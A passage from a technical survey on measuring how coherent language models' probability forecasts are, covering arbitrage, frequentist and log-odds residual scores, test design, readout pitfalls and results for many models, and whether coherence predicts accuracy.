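This profit is also a distance, at least for unconditional questions. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) shows that the largest guaranteed profit equals the divergence between the market's prices and the nearest coherent prices. For a logarithmic market maker, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gain in logarithmic score from using one set of probabilities instead of another when the first set is true. For a market maker that uses the Brier score, it is the squared Euclidean distance, which is 0.005 for both of the pairs above. The extra weight near 0 and 1 therefore comes from the logarithm, not from betting itself.

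### The failure threshold

Almost no set of forecasts is exactly coherent, so Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only when V is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster whose probabilities for a Democratic and a Republican win in the US presidential election total 110 percent. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.55, for example, score 0.01005. They acknowledge that the threshold is a convention, and they use it for all ten checks.

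The permitted gap shrinks towards the ends of the scale. Two wordings with forecasts of 50 and 59 percent pass, with a score of 0.008, but forecasts of 1 and 4 percent fail, and 0 and 1 percent narrowly fail. A model that rounds to whole percentages could produce that last failure by rounding 0.4 percent down and 0.6 percent up, so failures on very unlikely events should be checked for rounding before they are attributed to bad reasoning.

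### Standard deviations from a coherent forecaster

The second score of Paleka and colleagues, the frequentist metric, starts from a forecaster that has a coherent model of the world but gives imprecise forecasts. For each question, the forecaster simulates n possible futures and reports the fraction in which the event happens. If the true probability is p, this fraction has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Because the forecaster runs new simulations for each question, its answers to A and "not A" will rarely add up to exactly 1.

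The metric divides the observed gap by the spread that such sampling would produce. For negation it is

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The true probabilities are unknown, so the formula uses the forecasts in their place. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. The formula leaves out n, which affects only the threshold. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, which makes one standard deviation equal to 0.05 on this scale. They allow 2.58 standard deviations, which would contain 99 percent of a coherent sampler's results, so a check fails when v exceeds 0.129. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 (2.9 standard deviations) and fail, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, which score 0.303 (6.1 standard deviations).

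For rules that are inequalities, the score is zero if the forecasts satisfy the rule. Otherwise it measures how far they are past the limit, in the same units.

The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is and does not describe any actual model's variability. The metric also treats conditional forecasts as if they were as precise as the others. In the flight example, a real simulator would estimate the chance of a missed connection from only the 20% of its runs in which the flight was late. The formula does not account for this smaller sample, so it understates how much a coherent sampler would vary on conditional checks and makes those checks slightly too strict.

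For small violations of an equality, V is roughly half the square of v. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, v is 0.143, and half its square is 0.0102. The two scores therefore rank small violations in nearly the same order, but their averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster has a v of 0.4 on one check and 0 on three others, and a retrained version has 0.15 on all four. The average v rises from 0.10 to 0.15, while the average V falls from about 0.020 to 0.011.

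*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast, reports a similar result. On the Or check, the average arbitrage score fell by 12 percent after training, while the average frequentist score rose by 28 percent. This would make sense if training had reduced a few large violations and added many small ones.

### Recomposing an answer from its parts

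*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) focuses on one rule, the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event X is the sum, over every state z of some other fact, of P(z) × P(X given z). ExpEvidence is the two-state version. In Potash's test, the other fact is hidden, and the model must infer it from records in the prompt.

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The model answers five questions in separate sessions: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the Gazette is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, how likely the plant is to close if the Gazette is careful, and how likely it is to close if the Gazette is careless. An item with K hidden states has 1 + 2K questions.

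The correct probabilities are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless, with a 0.114 chance of closure in the first case and 0.374 in the second. Recomposing the answer gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Suppose a model gets all four parts right but answers 0.4 when asked directly. Potash's residual is the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the recomposed one, D:

r = log[P(X)/(1 − P(X))] − log[D/(1 − D)].

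Here r is −0.41 + 0.81, or about 0.41. A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than its parts imply. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A change from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as a change from 33 to 50 percent.

The residual doesn't show which answer is wrong. It can also reflect a simpler fault, because the model gives the probability of each hidden state separately and these may not add up to 1. Potash checked for this by rescaling the probabilities so that they did. The average residuals fell by at most 0.07 and the ranking of models barely changed, so this fault doesn't explain most of the incoherence.

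Potash keeps only items whose target and hidden-state probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose conditional probabilities differ clearly between states. If the hidden fact made no difference to X, a model could pass by giving the same answer every time.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also works in log-odds. It measures how far a model's odds between two hypotheses move after new evidence, and how far the model's own likelihoods imply they should move. Its score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the two. A correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. Potash's residual would reveal a comparable error, because it measures the size of the gap.

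### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A large residual can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording of the questions, or because they are inconsistent with each other in the same way under every wording. Potash separates these two causes by asking some items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Let rᵢₖ be the residual for item i in wording k. Potash writes it as

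rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the item's persistent residual and eᵢₖ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The calculation has three steps.

1. For each item, take the sample variance of the three residuals. The average over all items estimates σ², and its square root is the rewording noise.
2. For each item, average the three residuals and square the result. This overestimates μᵢ² because some noise survives in an average of three. The expected excess is σ²/3.
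3. Average these squares over all items and subtract σ²/3. The square root is the persistent residual. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

Suppose two models each answer one item in three wordings. The first has residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the second has −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The average absolute residual is 0.4 for both. The first has a variance of 0.01 and a mean of 0.4, so its persistent residual is √(0.16 − 0.003), or about 0.40. The second has a variance of 0.36 and a mean of zero, so its persistent residual is zero. (A real estimate needs many items.)

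Averaging over m wordings leaves μᵢ unchanged and cuts the noise variance to σ²/m. The typical size of the averaged residual is √(μ² + σ²/m), which shrinks towards μ as m grows but never falls below it. Potash estimates that GLM 5.3 has noise of 0.53 and a persistent residual of 0.11, while Gemini 3.8 Flash has noise of 0.50 and a persistent residual of 0.28. With one wording, the formula gives typical residuals of 0.54 for GLM and 0.57 for Gemini. With 25 wordings, it gives 0.15 and 0.30, so averaging removes nearly three-quarters of GLM's residual but only about half of Gemini's.

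Repeating a question in the same wording is a weaker remedy than varying the wording, because any effect of that wording stays in every answer. Fluri and colleagues asked a question four times in identical wording and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in their paraphrase test. Potash asked each of three wordings only once, so the noise estimate combines randomness with the effect of wording. An error common to all three counts as persistent, even if a fourth wording would remove it.

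The persistent part combines the average μᵢ, which Potash calls the direction, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of μᵢ between items. Its square is the sum of their squares. A fixed correction can remove the direction but not the spread. For example, a model whose direct answers are always too high by the same amount in log-odds has a direction but no spread, so a fixed correction would repair it.

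Because the method replaces negative results with zero, it tends to find some persistent incoherence even when there is none. Potash therefore treats incoherence as persistent only if the 95 percent interval excludes zero.

### Choosing between the scores

The table shows each score for pairs of forecasts for A and "not A". The last column is the log-odds gap between the forecast for A and the probability of A implied by the forecast for "not A".

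| Forecasts | Raw gap | Squared gap | Arbitrage | Frequentist | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0082 | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.143 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 and 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0103 | 0.135 | 1.42 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0571 | 0.303 | 2.50 |

Near 50 percent, the squared gap and the arbitrage metric are almost identical, so the choice between them matters only for likely or unlikely events. Log-odds change fastest near the ends of the scale and become infinite at 0 and 1. Potash therefore treats any answer below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 0.99 as 0.99, which affects 7 to 10 percent of each model's answers. Widening the limits to 0.001 and 0.999 raises Gemini's average residual from 0.26 to 0.37 and swaps its rank with GLM's. The ranking is otherwise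 stable and is the same on the plain probability scale.

The scores also handle noise differently. The arbitrage metric gives small gaps very little weight, since a gap one-tenth the size yields about one-hundredth of the profit. The frequentist metric compares the gap with an assumed amount of noise. Only Potash's method measures how much a particular model's forecasts vary, which takes three times as many queries.

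Arbitrage profits from different checks can be added because they are in the same currency. The total is what a trader would make by trading on each check with a new market maker. But as with the sum distance, one bad forecast that appears in five checks counts five times. Frequentist scores can be compared between checks, but they are in standard deviations, which don't add in the same way. Raw gaps for different rules can't be compared or added.

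A battery with more checks can still miss faults. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.4 each to a home win, a draw and an away win. The total is 1.2, but none of the ten checks applies unless the tester also asks about "home win or draw". The linear program finds the fault from the original three forecasts, with a guaranteed profit of 0.067 per unit staked.

Tolerances can also let faults go undetected. If three wordings of a question get 0.50, 0.59 and 0.67, each neighbouring pair passes at the 0.01 threshold, but the first and last differ by 0.17 and would fail if compared. Even with no tolerance, small groups of forecasts can pass when the whole set is incoherent, as any two of the three rain forecasts do.

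Single checks can be used where the linear program doesn't apply. For example, three of the ten checks (Cond, CondCond and ExpEvidence) involve conditional questions and products of forecasts. A failed check also shows which rule the forecasts broke, and a tester can write a check for almost any forecasting question without listing every possible world.

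## How incoherent current language models are

A coherence test can go wrong in two ways unrelated to the model's reasoning. The questions may lack the intended logical relation, or the software may misread the answers.

### Building questions with known relations

Andrews and Sarkar avoid ambiguous wording by defining events numerically. They divide a share's next-day return by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns, and split the possible results into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. The result will fall in exactly one range, so there are four worlds. Any selection of ranges is an event, which gives 2⁴ = 16 events, or 14 without the impossible one and the certain one. Every relation among these events follows from arithmetic, so nobody has to judge whether one question implies another.

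However, few people ask a chatbot whether a standardised return will fall between −1 and 0. Questions about elections or film ratings are closer to real use, but the relations between them are harder to guarantee. Paleka and colleagues take their questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and rely on the model screening described earlier to catch faulty groups of questions. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but say they may have missed some that a reader could take to describe a different event.

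Auditing the questions matters more as models improve, because faulty question pairs can account for a larger share of a better model's failures. Suppose 5 percent of the pairs in a test are faulty. They can explain only a small part of the failures if a model fails 55 percent of the pairs, but they could explain all the failures if a better model fails 4 percent.

Potash describes in detail the audit of one set of questions, drawn from HoVer, a dataset of claims that combine several facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash examined 1,500 claims, split the suitable ones into independent sub-claims and replaced the real names with invented ones. After a second Gemini pass, 908 claims remained. Claude, a model from a different company, rechecked those and rejected 59, or 6.5 percent. Errors that both Gemini and Claude missed would do little harm to the coherence test. A badly split claim would make the "correct"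 answer wrong, but the tested model's answers should still agree with one another, because the law of total probability holds for any event and any hidden fact.

### Misread answers

Researchers can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number, or by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the possible first words of its answer, such as "yes" and "no".

Dragonevskiy used first-word probabilities and had to discard the first run of the experiment. One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token (word fragment) of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. The analysis dropped any question group in which the permitted answers received less than half of the total probability. This check missed the error because the permitted answers received enough probability to pass, even though they were interpreted with the wrong meaning.

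Two more failures got past the same safeguard. In one, a template for reasoning models filled the position where the answer's first word should have been. In the other, answers in a numbered-choice format barely correlated with answers in the other formats, and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first. Dragonevskiy found all three problems by looking for guaranteed profits between formats. Large incoherence can therefore come from broken software, so researchers should check the raw answers before attributing a surprising result to the model.

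Two working readouts can also give different results. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels. In 480 pairs of questions, they asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 with first-word probabilities and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. The average sum was below 1 for first-word probabilities (0.74) and above 1 for written ones (1.05). With the first-word readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

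Qwen3.8-27B therefore has no single level of incoherence, even on one set of questions. The written number is the one that matters to someone reading a chatbot's reply, and Andrews and Sarkar use it, as does Potash. Some replies contain several numbers, so picking out the final one takes care. When Potash improved the program that does this, 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 1,890 answers changed. Potash checked each of the 125 by hand.

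### Fifteen models on the same share returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each pairing one share with one date between August and December 2025. In each session, the model saw the share's last 60 daily returns, with dates but without the company's name, and gave a probability for one of the 14 events.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked (95 percent interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). This score equals the largest change needed in any forecast, so a typical set of its answers can be made coherent by changing each forecast by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6.

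At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as high. A forecaster would get about the same score by giving a 70 percent chance both to an event happening and to it not happening. The other 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fall in between. Sampling error can't explain the spread, because the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero in 101 of the 105 pairs of models.

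The ranking depends on the set-up. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, and some models' training data may include the test period. A model that had memorized a day's return would answer every question about it with 0 or 1 and get a perfect coherence score. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the first test date, so memorization can't explain its result.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for all their follow-up experiments, partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. The effects below were therefore measured only on the best of the 15 models, and the others may respond differently.

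### Linking two shares or several days

One follow-up gave the model the histories of two shares, A and B. The model answered the 14 questions about each share and 16 more about combinations, such as A landing in its lowest range and B in its highest. Including the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline score itself. But adding events can never lower this score, so some increase was likely whatever the questions were.

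Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size. Each set consisted of eight events, four of them the ranges for share A and four of them combinations. In a "linked" set, the four combinations all involve the same range for A, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination involves a different range for A, and the only constraint is that it can't be more likely than that range. Linked sets scored 0.00097 higher on average. A similar comparison for one share over two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

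Taken together, the linked sets for two shares cover the same 16 combinations as the dispersed sets, so the higher score for linked sets reflects how tightly the logic constrains the answers more than how hard the individual questions are. A test made up mostly of loose inequalities will miss errors of this size.

When the prompt contained data on both shares, the answers about a single share became less coherent, even though the questions about that share had not changed. The prompt's wording also affected forecasts for the next day, which were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned two. This makes it hard to compare scores across horizons. Within each horizon, questions that combined several days raised the score.

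The researchers also asked about the first trading day after two, five or ten years. Mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day level. Researchers can measure the incoherence of these forecasts now, years before anyone can check their accuracy.

### Headlines and stray remarks

Giving the model more information had mixed effects. Incoherence went down when Andrews and Sarkar told the model how often past returns had fallen in each range, but rose sharply when they told it to count those frequencies itself and then apply its judgment, possibly because the printed frequencies are identical in every session, whereas the model can count or adjust differently from one session to the next. Naming the company caused a small increase in incoherence, and adding a news headline about it caused a large one. A headline may well justify changing a forecast, but it should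 move all 14 forecasts together.

In a further test, the researchers inserted one of seven notes from the person asking. They found significant increases for most of the notes, including these six:

- The person had coffee that morning.
- The person's phone battery is at 70 percent.
- The person has about 10 percent of their savings in the company.
- The person is scared about what the share might do.
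- The person feels optimistic.
- The person knows little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70 percent.

The last two had the largest effects, and irrelevant context of this kind could raise incoherence about tenfold.

A small pull is enough to do this. Suppose the gut feeling moves every answer 5 percent of the way towards 0.7. The forecasts for the four ranges then add up to 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 1.09 instead of 1. A bettor who splits a one-unit stake equally across all four tickets and sells them makes 0.0225, about eleven times the baseline profit. No single answer has moved by more than 3.5 percentage points, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to suspect it.

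Being swayed by the gut-feeling note is also the easiest to defend. The note appears with every question, so the person's hunch is 70 percent for an event in one session and 70 percent for its complement in another. A forecaster that takes such hunches slightly seriously is responding to different evidence in the two sessions, so its answers need not add up to 100 percent. This defense does not apply to the notes about the coffee and the phone battery.

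### Inferring a fact that nobody states

Potash ran the recomposition test on seven models, asking each to infer a hidden fact from records. The table gives the average gap between the direct and recomposed answers, and how much of that gap persists when the wording changes.

| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent part, with 95% interval | Reasoning tokens per answer |
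|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

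Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol show persistent incoherence, meaning that their intervals exclude zero. The intervals are wide because there are only 83 test cases, so the results don't rule out persistent incoherence in Grok or GLM. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its mean gap because it is calculated by squaring the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. DeepSeek's median gap is only 0.013, so the model is nearly exact on most items and badly off on a few.

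The direction of the errors differs between models. Haiku and DeepSeek tend to give direct answers that are higher than their parts imply, and Gemini tends to give lower ones. Even within one model, most of the persistent error varies from item to item, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it.

A model's probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models also did well on questions about batteries from two production lines, where technicians had used a different mix of fast and slow charging on each. They had to estimate how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. Only DeepSeek and GLM made a mistake, once each and on the same item. Each gave the share that kept their capacity among batteries that had actually been charged the given way, although it answered all the component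 questions correctly.

Most of the failures came from items with longer chains of inference. When the records stated every probability and the problem was a short calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Replacing the numbers with words such as "usually" made only a modest difference on items about a faulty pump, where six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11. On the HoVer items, where the claim is true only if several sub-claims are, the gaps with verbal probabilities were 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague language accounts for only part of this, since Haiku's gap was still 0.38 when those items stated all the numbers.

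Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. When a model reasoned longer about one wording than another, its answers were about as coherent, with correlations between reasoning length and coherence ranging from −0.08 to 0.13.

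This comparison covers natural variation in reasoning length but doesn't test the effect of switching reasoning off. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested that with three models in a game of twenty questions. It compared each model's beliefs about the hidden animal with the beliefs implied by the model's own probabilities for each answer. Reasoning substantially reduced the mismatch for all three. So some reasoning seems to help models update on evidence, but the thousands of extra tokens in Potash's data produced no visible improvement.

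### Where simple sums fail

The good results on simple sums depend on the task. Besides Qwen, Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. When Jev was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts. These questions call for judgment about meaning and medical evidence, whereas Potash's records often contain the numbers needed for a calculation.

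*From Prompts to Posteriors* found frequent failures on questions about real future events, such as whether a film would reach a 95 percent rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The paper used 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. (Within one conversation the rates were far lower.)

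That failure rate counts every Dutch book, however small the inconsistency behind it. It can't be compared directly with the 0.2-point errors of GPT-OSS-120B, which measure the size of the inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B would also do badly on a yes-or-no count, since it allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on nearly half of its stock-days.

### Coherent in one format, incoherent across two

Dragonevskiy tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about capitals, mountains, rivers and fictional objects. Two question formats passed the readout checks, yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English. The median guaranteed profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, which met the condition Dragonevskiy had set before the run for abandoning the research programme.

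| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across the two formats | Average gap between the two forecasts | Statements with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 0.13 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.14 | 8% |

The results across formats come from a later analysis of the same data, so they are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. They have some support from a second measurement, in which Dragonevskiy tested the 1.5B model on other items before a training experiment and again found a substantial mean profit across formats, of about 0.10.

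The 7B model's errors were concentrated in a few subjects. The median profit on negation and paraphrase bets was zero for capitals, but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for comparisons of river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. A profit that high is possible only when the model is nearly certain of two answers that contradict each other.

The low medians within a format are also less reassuring than they look. The 3B and 7B Qwen models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on most items, including those about fictional objects. A model that is certain about everything can still be coherent, so Dragonevskiy attributes part of the apparent improvement with size to overconfidence. SmolLM3-3B's probabilities were more sensible, with much higher confidence on real subjects than on fictional ones.

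In the Russian format, the 1.5B model was also less coherent on negation than its overall median suggests. Its median profit on a statement and its negation was 0.47, which means the two probabilities added up to nearly 0 or nearly 2. Paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparison lowered the overall median.

### Earlier models

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5-turbo's were off by more than 0.2 in 53 percent of pairs, and GPT-4's in 11 percent. On paraphrases, the rate of strong violations was 31 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, where the rate fell from 69 to 59 percent. However, the cut-off for that rule was far stricter, so the high rates don't prove that conditional questions were harder.

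Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found a different pattern in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, then combined the forecasts into sums that equal zero when forecasts are coherent. The errors nearly cancelled in sums with as many plus signs as minus signs. Sums with more plus signs came out too high, and two extra plus signs produced a larger error than one. People's judgments show the same pattern. The larger model in each family made smaller errors, but none of the models was fully coherent.

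One explanation is that each forecast is pulled towards 50 percent. In the model that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a forecaster draws N mental samples of an event with probability p and combines them with a prior of strength β. Its average forecast is then

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, the forecast for an event with probability p is 0.8p + 0.1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.8 for "A or B". These are coherent because the first two add up to the third. The corresponding forecasts are 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. This happens because their sum includes the added 0.1 twice, while the third forecast includes it only once. An alternative theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern, and the data don't distinguish between the two theories.

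This explanation fits only some of Jev's more recent results. Since exactly one of three labels applies, coherent forecasts for single labels must average 1/3, and forecasts for "either of the other two" must average 2/3. Li and colleagues found averages of 0.380 and 0.624, which are both closer to 50 percent by similar amounts. But forecasts for "not X", which describes the same event as "either of the other two", averaged 0.674 and so showed no pull towards 50 percent. Such a pull also can't explain why Qwen's first-word probabilities were too low for all three kinds of statement.

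Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks on several models from 2024. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached the failure threshold of 0.01 on the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% |
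| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% |

Consequence and And have the lowest failure rates in most comparisons. This is expected because both are inequalities, which allow a range of forecasts. Failure rates also vary with the source of the questions. With the same model and threshold, Cond failed 41 percent of the time on one question set and 66 percent on the other.

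### What carries over and what nobody has tested

The studies agree that incoherence goes beyond rounding and random variation in many models, including recent ones. GLM 5.3 is a partial exception, since most of its measured incoherence comes from rewording. The studies also agree that strong results on one relation do not reliably predict strong results on others. For example, Jev does better on negation than on three-way sums, and Potash's models add up the states of a hidden fact correctly but make mistakes when they reason through it.

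Levels of incoherence generalize much less well across tasks. Li and colleagues found that Jev's average negation error was 0.080 on everyday language and 0.036 on medical abstracts. They also cite others' audits, which measured 0.016 for sorting texts by topic and 0.045 for judging examples. Because the same model's error on the same rule varied fivefold across these tasks, a single published figure describes a model on one task and should not serve as a general rating.

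Bigger or newer models are not always more coherent. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that coherence improves with size, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. But Dragonevskiy's 7B model was less consistent across formats than the 3B model from the same family.

The five studies from 2026 have no tested model in common, and they use different scores. They therefore don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B would also do well on Potash's hidden facts, or whether Claude Opus 5.5 would stay coherent on share returns. Testing a shared set of models would settle this cheaply, since Potash spent about 4 dollars on the full run for GPT-6.1 Sol.

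Andrews and Sarkar also tested irrelevant remarks on only one model and one kind of question. Less coherent models might be more easily swayed, or their answers might already be so inconsistent that a remark about coffee adds little further inconsistency. None of these studies measures coherence when a forecaster searches the web, where it could find different articles in two sessions and so answer from different evidence. Dragonevskiy compared Russian yes-or-no questions with English true-or-false ones, so the disagreement could come from the language, the answer format or both.

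## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

A tester can measure incoherence as soon as a model answers, without waiting for outcomes. Incoherence scores would be more useful if they also indicated which forecasts will turn out right. Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, but that part is usually small.

### The error that incoherence guarantees

The outcomes always form one of the worlds, and every world belongs to the coherent set, so the forecasts can't be closer to the outcomes than to the nearest coherent list. The Brier score will therefore be at least D²/n, where D is the Euclidean distance from the forecasts to the coherent set and n is the number of forecasts. For the rain forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, D² is 0.0033 and the bound is 0.0011. The actual score will be between 0.163 and 0.297, depending on where it rains.

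Most of a Brier score comes from unavoidable chance, so it is fairer to compare the bound with the avoidable part. Suppose each event has a correct probability given the available information. These probabilities are also coherent, so the mean squared gap between them and the forecasts is also at least D²/n. On average, incoherence adds at least that much to the unavoidable part of the score.

For the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, we know the guaranteed profit d, which is the largest-coordinate distance. D is at least d and at most d√n, so the bound lies between d²/n and d². For 14 forecasts with Mistral Small 3.2's average profit of 0.1994, the bound is between 0.003 and 0.04. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, so incoherence on this scale could explain a noticeable part of the difference between them. For GPT-OSS-120B, whose average profit was about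 0.002, the bound is at most 0.000004, so we learn almost nothing from it about the model's accuracy.

*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured how much of a model's error can be detected by comparing its forecasts for the same event. The study used 1,000 small artificial populations, for which the correct probabilities could be calculated exactly. When a model gives two forecasts for the same event, their average error is half the gap between them, plus the distance from the correct probability to the interval between them. In one case the correct probability was 0.694, and Jev gave 0.84 to a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when choosing between two options. The average error was 0.211. Half the gap accounts for 0.065 of this, and the other 0.146 is error that both answers share, which can't be detected by comparing them.

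Across all the populations, Kev, an open-weight model that also returns probabilities directly, had a smaller average gap between its two answers than Jev (0.063 against 0.194) but a larger average error (0.294 against 0.186). Half the gap accounted for only 11 percent of Kev's average error, compared with 52 percent of Jev's. On a task with several categories, Kev was more accurate than Jev, but the sum of its forecasts for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, against 0.09 for Jev.

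### Coherent forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster who picks a possible world arbitrarily and is certain of it is coherent, because every world is a corner of the coherent set. If this forecaster is sure of rain in both cities and both stay dry, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, against whom no logical bet yields a sure profit.

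A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything is also coherent for many sets of events. In the rain example, its answers are coherent because they fit a 50 percent chance of rain in both cities and a 50 percent chance of rain in neither. It scores 0.25 whatever the weather, and the incoherent forecasts score better if it rains in exactly one city. Of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, this forecaster fails only But, Cond and CondCond.

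A forecaster can pass even a complete coherence test while knowing nothing about the subject. Someone ignorant about shares could give each of Andrews and Sarkar's four return ranges a 25 percent chance, then add these up to get the chances of the other events. The 14 forecasts would be perfectly coherent, and their Brier score would be 0.2143 whichever range the return fell in. The least accurate of the 15 models scored worse than this, at 0.2157, and the most accurate scored only 0.018 better.

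Overconfidence produces misleadingly good coherence scores in real models. Dragonevskiy measured overconfidence in the Qwen models as 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This score is 0 for a forecast of 50 percent and 1 for certainty. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere, and its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a forecast of about 5 or 95 percent. An honest answer to a question about an invented object would be close to 50 percent, so publishing this score for such questions alongside the coherence score would expose the problem.

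### Comparing models

Models that are more coherent tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared incoherence with Brier scores for 14 forecasters on questions from forecasting sites and for 12 on questions from news articles. They excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25. Including them would have made the relationship look stronger. In the table, a positive correlation means that the more incoherent forecasters were less accurate.

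| Check | Sites, arbitrage | News, arbitrage | Sites, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
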